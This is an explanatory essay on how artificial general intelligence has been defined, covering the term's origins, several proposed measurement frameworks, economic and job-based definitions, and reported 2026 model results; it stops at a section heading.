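# Defining artificial general intelligence, and how general human intelligence is

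## The term AGI and what a definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system competent across a wide range of problems. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does one kind of thing, such as translating text or playing a board game, and cannot apply what it has learned to anything else. Researchers mostly agree on this much, but they differ over which problems count, how well the system must handle them, and whether people are the right standard. Several companies nonetheless say they intend to build AGI, and in September 2026 OpenAI suggested that its new model Astra might already be AGI or come close, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Musser thinks the field reached AGI years ago by some older definitions, and that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

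### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, presented that November. The paper argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would make a confrontation between armed states unstable. Gubrud observed that people limit how many weapons a country can produce, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. Machines that could replace them would remove that limit. These machines would rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs a human mind, such as organising a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. Under this definition, a machine qualifies if it can take over a person's job,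 however little its workings resemble a brain.

The people who later popularized the term did not get it from Gubrud. Around 2002, two AI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for a better title and getting "artificial general intelligence" from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Peter Voss, another contributor, gave Intel a slightly different account in an interview, saying that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the title together. Springer published Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* in November 2006. In the preface, they wrote that this body of work had never had a name and that they were now giving it one. Goertzel learned of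 Gubrud's paper only later.

The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using for roughly the same idea. Goertzel objected that the term disparaged other systems, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, by implying that they were weak. He also objected that the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a different claim, about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General intelligence" also had a useful connection to psychology, where g is the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests.

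The new name distinguished AGI from most of the AI research of its day. The book's first chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, classes chess, medical diagnosis, car driving, algebra and theorem proving as narrow AI tasks. AGI would be a program that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself. Pennachin and Goertzel doubted that work on separate subproblems would add up to such a program, because the best way to build one part of a mind in isolation is often a poor way to build it as part of a whole. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the name as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, recalls in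 the same article that the name was a pejorative, used to divide colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. Bryson adds that some of the supposedly frivolous work, including game playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

A small research community grew up around the name. According to Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University whose online introduction to the field is also titled *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), about forty researchers attended a first workshop in 2006, and a conference series followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. The researchers at that first workshop did not agree on what AGI was.

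### Task, environment, breadth and proficiency

A handful of ordinary words carry most of the weight in the definitions, and they need pinning down.

A task is a piece of work with some way of telling success from failure. Winning a game of chess is a task, and a chess program is a system built for that task and little else. An environment is whatever the system acts on and gets information from, together with the rules that decide what happens next. One environment can contain many tasks. The chess program's environment is a board, the rules of chess and an opponent, while an office worker's includes an inbox, software, colleagues and procedures that may change.

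Proficiency is how well a system does a given task. A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers instantly and without error, so it is far more proficient at multiplication than any person. Breadth is how many different kinds of task a system can handle. An office worker has much more breadth than a calculator, because the same person can draft a letter, book a trip, notice a wrong invoice and calm down an angry customer, without being exceptional at any of these. Musser applies the same distinction to language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text. The first large ones were already general, though they were barely articulate.

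In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, including Legg, proposed a scheme for grading AI systems on these two dimensions, which they call performance and generality. Their definition of generality, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". Breadth measured this way depends on the threshold. The office worker's list of tasks is long if the work only has to be passable, but it may shrink to nothing if the work has to match the top one per cent of skilled adults. A claim that a system is general is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the threshold.

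Morris and colleagues' scheme has only two settings for breadth, narrow and general. It classes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a "Virtuoso Narrow AI" because it performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults in a single domain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer five levels of generality, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these depend on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. Degrees seem the better choice, because a system can do far more than a calculator and still far less than a clerk. But they require counting tasks, and there is no agreed way to do that. Chess could be one task, or several hundred if every variant and time limit is a separate one. Scientific American pointed out that Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks to use, or how many separate a narrow system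 from a general one.

### The questions behind the definitions

Better test results have not so far settled what AGI is. In 2023 a team at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and a loud argument followed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence. Much of the disagreement comes from different answers to four questions, which authors often leave unstated.

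A definition of AGI must settle whether a system has to be able to do a task already or only be able to learn it. A new employee who has never seen the firm's payroll software cannot run the payroll on Monday but probably can by the end of the month. A machine might arrive knowing the software perfectly and be unable to learn its replacement. Which of the two is more general depends on whether learning counts. Early AGI researchers mostly thought it did. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that AGI has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". They didn't specify there how much experience is proper, and a system could need ten examples or ten billion. Whether an AGI must learn from as few examples as a person needs is actively disputed, according to *Artificial general intelligence*, a topic page from the engineering association IEEE.

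Then there is the range of tasks. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, distinguish four:

- Anything at all, which takes in tasks of no interest to anyone, such as continuing an arbitrary sequence of numbers generated by an arbitrary program.
- Anything important, whether or not people can do it. Predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence belongs here.
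- Anything humans can do, juggling and gossip included.
- Anything humans can do that is important, which in practice usually means paid work.

The word "important" in this list is hard to define. Pay is a convenient measure of importance, but it leaves out raising one's own children. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on tasks that "have utility" in their own proposal, but acknowledge that they have not defined utility.

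Goldfeder, Wyder and their co-authors Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv combine these two questions into a map. One axis runs from doing to learning and the other across the ranges of task. Four definitions that come up repeatedly in the debate are Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence (2007), Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency (2019), the definition in OpenAI's charter (2018), and the one that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. They fall in different places:

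| Definition | Do or learn | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Do | Anything computable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Do | What humans can do |
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Important things humans can do |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Learn | A stated scope, in practice human-like |

The top row is open to argument. Legg and Hutter score an agent by its results, which is why their definition falls under "do", but an agent in an unfamiliar environment gets good results largely by learning as it goes. The paper that contains the map favours the learning end and proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which combines "learning" with "anything important". One reason it gives is that speed of learning is measurable, whereas a definition based on doing requires tests of an ever-growing list of tasks. This is only partly convincing, because measuring how fast a system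 learns still requires someone to choose a list of tasks for it to learn.

The map has no axis for physical ability. Early descriptions of a generally intelligent machine included physical work. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a test often credited to Steve Wozniak of Apple asks a machine to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. Definitions later narrowed because robots were slow to get better at handling objects, not because anyone had found that physical work takes no intelligence. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) describes the shift from any task a person can do, to any task a person can do at a computer, to most of the economically valuable computer tasks. Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability adds to a system's generality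 but isn't required for it. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including months-long projects. A system that could run a hotel's bookings, accounts and advertising but could not handle objects might well meet METR's definition, though it would fail Wozniak's test.

Tools and notes complicate any comparison between machines and people, because both can do more with them. An accountant with a spreadsheet can reconcile thousands of entries, but without a spreadsheet, paper or pencil may struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers. Pennachin and Goertzel remarked that people resort to the cumbersome, slow methods of mathematics and programming for problems that the brain has no built-in machinery to solve. Language models now do something similar when they pass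 a calculation to another program. What a model can do this way depends on its harness, the software around it during a test, which controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. A useful comparison gives tools to both sides or to neither, depending on the question. Both should have them if the question is whether a machine could replace the accountant, but not if it is what a mind can manage unaided.

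A definition of AGI can leave out consciousness. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that there is no falsifiable test for it, and the definitions discussed here concern what a system can observably do or learn.

### General and human-level

"AGI" and "human-level AI" describe different properties, though people often use the terms almost interchangeably. "General" refers to breadth. "Human-level" means equal to people on some set of tasks, and its meaning is unclear until someone specifies which people and which tasks.

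Voss (2002) describes a continuum of adaptability that runs from genetically fixed responses, through the flexible learning of an animal such as a dog, to human learning. A machine with a dog's flexibility would show the difference between generality and human-level ability. If left in an unfamiliar house, it would learn where the food is, which noises matter, how the latch on the back door works and who will feed it when it begs, all without a programmer having prepared it for that house. It would be fairly general, with more breadth than any chess program, but it would be very bad at conversation and arithmetic and far below human level on most of what people do. AlphaGo is the opposite case, since it plays Go better than people but has almost no breadth.

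People differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from this that "human-level" has no fixed reference point and amounts to a "sociological comparison". That seems right when the phrase is used without qualification, but a more specific version, such as "as good as the median skilled adult at translating contracts", is a usable standard. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) also distinguishes "human-level", which means thinking as well as people do, from "human-like", which means thinking in the way they do. A system can be one without being the other.

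Popular usage now blurs the terms too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say "AGI" today mean superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine has a soul. The early AGI researchers expected machines to surpass the human level eventually and saw nothing special about that level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point". He also holds that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others.

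A machine that matches people at everything they do is human-level by definition, but it is harder to say whether it is also highly general. That depends on how much of the whole range of tasks people can do or learn to do, which cannot be settled by defining generality as human ability. Goldfeder and colleagues accuse much of the field of this circular reasoning, in which "general" is defined in human terms and humanity is then held up as the model of it. If people can do, or learn to do, most of what any mind could usefully do, "human-level" and "general" can still be used interchangeably without much harm. But a machine could match people at everything they do and still be quite limited if human abilities cover only a small part of that range.

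## AGI as matching human abilities or doing human jobs

Definitions of AGI usually compare machines with people, because people are the only agreed example of a general intelligence. Some definitions make the comparison one ability at a time. Under others, a machine qualifies based only on whether it can do the jobs that people do. The two approaches can give different results. For example, a bright eighteen-year-old with no profession has nearly all the abilities but can do few of the jobs.

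### Percentiles of skilled adults

The levels of AGI that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 each come in a narrow and a general version. The levels themselves are grades of performance:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
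| Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

A general system gets the highest level that it reaches on most tasks, even if it does far better on a few. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging AGI overall. They thought that Competent AGI came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI. They matched OpenAI's definition with Exceptional AGI, two levels higher, so a system could meet most earlier writers' definitions well before it met OpenAI's.

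The percentiles refer to adults who already have the relevant skill. To grade a machine's written English, for example, Morris and colleagues would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible for any single task, but across many tasks it sets a standard that no person meets. A median accountant is at the 50th percentile of accountants but would not rank among programmers, Portuguese translators or chess players. A "Competent AGI" would have the skills of a great many ordinary professionals at once, which is more than the name suggests.

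Morris and colleagues did not propose a test. They thought nobody could list everything a general intelligence might do, so testers would have to keep adding tasks, including some that require learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A system would need to pass a very high share of them, though probably not all, since individual people's abilities are also uneven and they still count as generally intelligent. To show that a system is not AGI, testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Morris and colleagues also wanted the definition to depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. A machine able to practise medicine would get credit for that ability even if the law kept it out of hospitals.

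### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to supply the list of tasks that Morris and colleagues had left open. By their definition, a system counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over about a century.

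The model is based on factor analysis, in which researchers give many people many different tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. People who do well at repeating a list of digits backwards also tend to do well at other tasks that involve holding things in mind, so psychologists infer that these tasks share an underlying ability. Repeating this across many kinds of test produces a hierarchy, with narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom, broad abilities such as visual processing above them, and general intelligence at the top. Most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have followed this model since the late 1990s or 2000s. Psychologists found these abilities by comparing people, which leaves open whether the same abilities also describe machines.

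Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the model and gave each a weight of 10%. They then graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 | 4 |
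| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, reading others' beliefs | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without invention | 4 | 4 | 0 |
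| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | Reaction time, reading speed, quick sums | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 | 30 |

The "AGI Score" is the sum of the column. GPT-5 scores 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57, and a score of 100 signifies AGI. Of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4, 10 came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked, and 13 came from mathematics and reasoning.

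Each ability has smaller parts with their own weights. Memory retrieval, for instance, has 6 points for fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and 4 for not making things up. Both models got 4 points for fluency and none for the other part. One of the questions used to test for making things up is about the strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. GPT-5 lost three points in on-the-spot reasoning, two on induction and one on adaptation. The adaptation task is a card-sorting test used with patients, in which the test-taker must work out the unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

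These scores are rough. The framework describes tasks and gives examples, and a grader decides by hand whether a system can do them, scoring mostly in steps of a whole percentage point. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other graders could give different scores. They see grading by hand as an advantage because a fixed set of questions can leak into a model's training data, while a grader can always make up new ones. However, two published scores are hard to compare unless the same people produced both.

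### What the total hides

Adding up the scores assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Suppose one system scores 9 out of 10 in each of ten abilities, and another scores 10 in nine of them and 0 in long-term memory storage. Both total 90. The first system is slightly below a well-educated adult at everything. The second cannot recall the name of a person it met yesterday, what was on the shopping list, or which balance sheet format the office agreed on this week, all examples taken from the framework itself. As an employee, it would do brilliant work each day but need full retraining the next morning.

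Hendrycks and colleagues use nearly the same example. They call the condition "amnesia", warn that the total score could mislead, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores with it. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. If that comparison is right, adding the scores is the wrong way to combine them.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) describes an alternative that fits the engine analogy better. A system reaches a given level only if its worst result within each family of abilities clears that family's threshold, so strength in mathematics cannot make up for a failure of memory. But such a strict rule also loses information. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero if judged only by their weakest ability, which would hide the 30 points of progress between them. Reporting the full profile avoids both problems but gives up the single number that made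 the framework attractive.

The equal weights also affect the total, but only modestly. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to about 51. Dropping speed and weighting the other nine abilities equally would instead raise it to 60. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings would be reasonable, but mild changes like these leave GPT-5 far below 100.

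Newer models are harder to place. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the framework still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% therefore describes a model from 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones. Developers often get around missing long-term memory by giving a model a very long text that includes everything it needs to know. In their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that this workaround would fail for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (roughly, "GPT-6 is already so strong, so why won't we call it AGI?"), published in 2026 by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work on its own for several days on tasks that span several occupations. So the workaround has gone further than they expected. The same article reports that Astra invents useful notation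 for itself while solving an unfamiliar problem, but then discards it and cannot build on it in the next task. This is close to the weakness that the zero was meant to record.

Most people would not score 100% either. The sample questions include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the aims of the Congress of Vienna, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and an integral from a calculus course. Others require picking out the higher of two notes, or following a stream of sounds and a stream of images at once and spotting repeats in both. A historian could lose 4 points for never having studied calculus or probability, 2 for being unable to keep a beat or judge a melody, 1 for being poor at rotating shapes in the mind, and 3 for being too slow on three of the ten speed tests. That would give a score of 90 to a successful, well-educated adult of a familiar kind. A person who is deaf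 from birth would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but no one would doubt their general intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than having a college degree. Their definition uses a different standard, the "well-educated adult", and if that means a typical graduate, 100% is too high a bar. There is also good reason to distrust any threshold set on the total, since the historian and the amnesic machine both score 90%, although the historian is plainly a general intelligence and the machine is a doubtful case.

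### DeepMind's profiles

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, criticize earlier frameworks, including Hendrycks's, for lacking solid comparisons with human performance. Their proposal comes from Google DeepMind, and Morris and Legg are co-authors. It reports a profile of abilities instead of a total score, and compares AI systems with a sample of real adults rather than an imagined one.

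Burnell and colleagues start from ten faculties. They consider eight of these building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. The list overlaps with Hendrycks's but divides abilities differently. Burnell and colleagues don't list mathematics or reading as faculties, and they measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They do list metacognition and social cognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues scatter across other headings or barely cover.

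The procedure has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them. They should vary in format and in how hard people find them.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and the same access to external tools. The sample should represent the adult population, limited to those with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States).
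3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its profile.

Burnell and colleagues describe what different profiles would suggest about a system, but do not name a score at which it becomes AGI. A system below the human median in one or more of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median in all ten should do well in many real settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

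The middle profile is a higher bar than "as capable as the average person", because few people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the ten scores were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be (one half multiplied by itself ten times). Scores on mental tests tend to go together, which raises the figure. If they follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, each score can be treated as a random draw of its own minus a random draw common to all ten. A person is then above the median in every faculty exactly when the common draw is the lowest of the eleven, which has a chance of one in eleven, or about 9%. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but most people would fall short at any realistic value. Hardly anyone would reach the 99th percentile in all ten.

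The profiles are still useful because they make a machine's weakest faculty easy to see, which the AGI Score does not. But if "above the median in everything" were later made the definition of AGI, most of the human sample would fail it.

When DeepMind released the framework, half of its profile also lacked adequate tests. The company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties where existing tests fell furthest short. Burnell and colleagues also decided to test each system whole, including any tools its makers have built in, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They admit that a better harness then makes the same model look more intelligent.

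### Which human?

Filling in a tax return is something that people at every level of skill attempt. Imagine 100 returns that range from a single wage slip to a family business with property in two countries, and a machine that gets 70 of them right. The human results in this table are invented, but the order is realistic:

| Compared with | Returns right | Machine at least equal? | Definition with a similar standard |
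|---|---|---|---|
| The average adult | 35 | Yes | Close to the median of Burnell and colleagues' sample |
| A well-educated adult | 55 | Yes | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| The median tax accountant | 80 | No | "Competent" in Morris and colleagues |
| The top 1% of tax accountants | 92 | No | "Exceptional" in Morris and colleagues |
| The best specialist for each return | 99 | No | "Superhuman" in Morris and colleagues |

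The same machine is human-level in two of the rows and falls short in three. Even a precise standard leaves room for argument. Morris and colleagues compare a machine with adults who have the relevant skill, but it isn't obvious who has the skill of doing taxes. The machine falls short of Competent if the comparison is with accountants, but it probably passes if the comparison is with everyone who fills in their own return.

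The bottom row shows the result of combining all experts' abilities in one definition. No accountant knows all of the tax code, so a machine that equals the best specialist on each return is better than any individual accountant. Applied to all professions, this standard requires one system to have a whole society's expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly rule this out, but one of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* sets a similar standard, requiring a machine to perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans".

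A common objection to such definitions is that almost nobody would satisfy them. People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes nearly all of them is flawed. It also lets a writer mislead readers by introducing AGI as "human-level", applying a test that only a genius could pass, and concluding that human-level machines are far away. Defenders of these demanding definitions reply that people cared about AGI because of prospects such as new science, mass unemployment or loss of control over machines, which involve things that most individuals cannot do. A machine as capable as an average person would not have those effects, or at least not through its abilities alone.

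Both sides have a point, and their disagreement mostly goes away if the two milestones have different names. The website Keep the Future Human distinguishes general-purpose AI that performs at an average human level from AI that performs most tasks at an expert level. The objection shows that expert-level performance shouldn't be required for general intelligence, but that standard can still be used to predict what will happen to accountants, because clients hire them for their expertise.

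Another solution is to pick a test that many individuals pass. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes one from Goertzel, in which a robot must enrol at a university, take classes as the other students do and get its degree. Millions of people have done this, but each studied only one or two subjects. The test therefore measures whether a machine can learn a profession, but not how many it has already learned. A related solution is to compare the machine with an ordinary person who has had, say, a month of training for the task. This avoids penalising people for not knowing things they never had reason to learn, such as the rules of chess.

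When deciding whether to use an AI system, it is often best to compare it with whoever would otherwise do the work. Nielsen (2023) argues in *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human* that the comparison should be with the average unaided person, because comparing the system with perfection or the single best human delays useful tools. This is right where an average unaided person is the real alternative, but it can be too lenient where people already have tools that help them. Morris and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where the alternative is a driver with modern safety aids, so comparing the car with a driver who lacks them is uninformative.

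### Jobs as the measure

Economic definitions avoid some of this by letting employers set the standard. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in 2005 that an "employment test" should replace Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. As quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, Nilsson wanted programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, and proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. This is a lower bar than most later definitions set, because the machine doesn't have to outperform anyone.

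Nilsson took a sample of 22 jobs from a public list of occupations, including receptionist, paralegal, computer programmer, roofer's helper, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. At least eight of the 22 consist mainly of manual work, so software without a body could do at most 14 (64%). Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too hard, and replied, "After all, humans do all of those things."

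Humans collectively can do all the important human jobs, but no single person can. MIRI makes this point while proposing a more exact version of the jobs test, with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. No individual could pass the exams for a long list of jobs, although an unusually able person might pass nearly any one of them after enough training. MIRI's author still preferred this test to the alternatives, because a machine with perfect memory and no need for sleep should be able to train for all of the jobs. However, licensing exams are a weak substitute for the jobs themselves, because they last only a few hours, while a job involves years of working with colleagues, meeting deadlines and correcting mistakes.

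MIRI also notes that Nilsson changed his test within the same article. He first required programs to perform the jobs, but later decided that being able to automate them was enough, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. Morris and colleagues later made the same choice when they did not require deployment. Under such a test, a capable machine can pass even if laws, unions or slow management keep it out of work. Employment figures would be a poor substitute. Huxiu cites, among other findings, a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff, and a finding that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. These results point in opposite directions, and neither measures what the machines can do.

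The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most of the terms in this definition are ambiguous.

"Outperform" might mean doing work to a higher standard, or just doing it faster and more cheaply. Goertzel told Musser in September 2026 that he could have done everything GPT-6 Astra did himself, but that it was faster. An employer might well call that outperforming, while a scientist looking for new ideas might not. "Humans" could again mean average adults or experts, although the reference to valuable work suggests the people who now get paid for it. "Work" could include manual work, but Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not intend this, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

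Whether a machine does "most" of the valuable work depends on how one measures work. In a town with ten care workers who earn $20,000 each and two surgeons who earn $200,000 each, a machine that outperforms only the surgeons covers two thirds of the work by pay but one sixth by number of workers.

The list of valuable work also changes as machines take it over. If software translates documents for almost nothing, translation loses most of its market value, so it counts for less and less under a definition based on current prices. The simplest remedy is to freeze the list at a date, such as all paid work in 2018. Nilsson's buggy whip example shows the same problem from the other side. Morris and colleagues add that some uses of intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional understanding, may have no clear price, though they concede that novels and good management bring in money.

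OpenAI has not always used its charter's definition of AGI. In 2024, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defined AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and did not mention work. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeated that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but did not define AGI. The charter, with the original definition, was still on the company's website in June 2026.

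### Profit and the iPhone

According to a 2024 press report cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI and its largest partner, Microsoft, treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. This definition is useful in a contract because accountants can verify profit but not general intelligence.

Huxiu reports that the companies have since replaced the AGI trigger in their agreement with a fixed term. At a press briefing on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era, and one of them asked whether he was formally announcing that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a concept of mission and spirit. While the trigger existed, declaring AGI could have had contractual consequences. OpenAI's executives can now use the word more freely, so outsiders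 learn less from their use of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues object to economic definitions of AGI by pointing out that the iPhone generates billions in value but is not generally intelligent. This objection defeats the profit criterion, because a popular phone or a narrow program that sets advertising prices could earn $100 billion without being able to hold a conversation or learn a card game. The criterion can also exclude machines that are generally intelligent. If several companies built machines that could do any job, and competition pushed the price down to the cost of electricity, the machines would transform the economy but might earn their makers very little.

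The example is a much weaker objection to the definition in OpenAI's charter and to Nilsson's test. An iPhone is not highly autonomous, does not outperform people at most kinds of work, and could not fill any of the 22 jobs on Nilsson's list. Both definitions exclude it because they depend on how many kinds of work a machine can do, which is at least a crude measure of breadth.

A bundle of narrow programs is a harder case for these definitions. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines the best specialised programs of the day into one system. In 2013 such a system would have been terrible at most tasks. But suppose engineers kept adding to it until it had a separate program for every occupation on the list, with no program able to learn anything outside its own. It would pass the employment test and, if the programs were good enough, meet the charter's definition too. If a new occupation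 then appeared, the system couldn't do it until engineers wrote another program. Anyone who thinks general intelligence includes coping with the unfamiliar will deny that this system is AGI. Someone who only wants to know whether people will still have jobs may not care about the difference until the new occupation becomes important.

Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this by separating the two ideas. They reserve "AGI" for human-level mental ability and use "Replacement AI" for a machine that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Either could in principle come first. A machine with an AGI Score of 100% might lack a tax accountant's specialised knowledge, as most well-educated adults do.

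### Paid work in 2026

Results on work-like tests in 2026 are high but uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of operating a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Each figure is a success rate on a particular set of tasks, and nobody chose the tasks in proportion to how much the economy pays for them. The 41.4% is therefore not the share of office work that Astra can take over. Even completing 41% of the assignments in an actual job would not amount to filling 41% of that job.

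Reliability matters more to an employer than a peak result. Huxiu reports that Astra can independently do 12 hours of work, more than a full working day, at a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%. An employer who needs four out of five assignments done properly therefore has to split the work into pieces of about an hour and check each one, which is more like supervising a trainee than replacing an employee.

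Running a whole business is a harder test. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 to see whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months, a test that Morris and colleagues discuss as another economic definition. In a smaller real-life version, an AI ran a shop in San Francisco on its own. According to Huxiu, the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the AI fell behind with the rent and approved requests for time off without thinking them through. These errors are informative because paying the rent on time takes no rare expertise, though this is only one shop, and many new shops with human owners also lose money.

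The day after Astra's release, Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, concluded that the public evidence did not yet show superiority at most economically valuable work. That was a fair reading under the charter's wording. The results fit Nilsson's measure better because it can be expressed as a fraction. Machines can now do part of the work in many of the desk jobs on that list, although, judging by these figures, they need a person nearby for much of it.

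## Intelligence as performance across all computable environments

Comparing machines with people works badly for a machine very unlike a person, and it cannot show how general people are. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply equally to a person, a dog, a fly or a chatbot. They collected expert definitions of intelligence, summarized them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined each part of that phrase mathematically, without reference to people.

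### The formula

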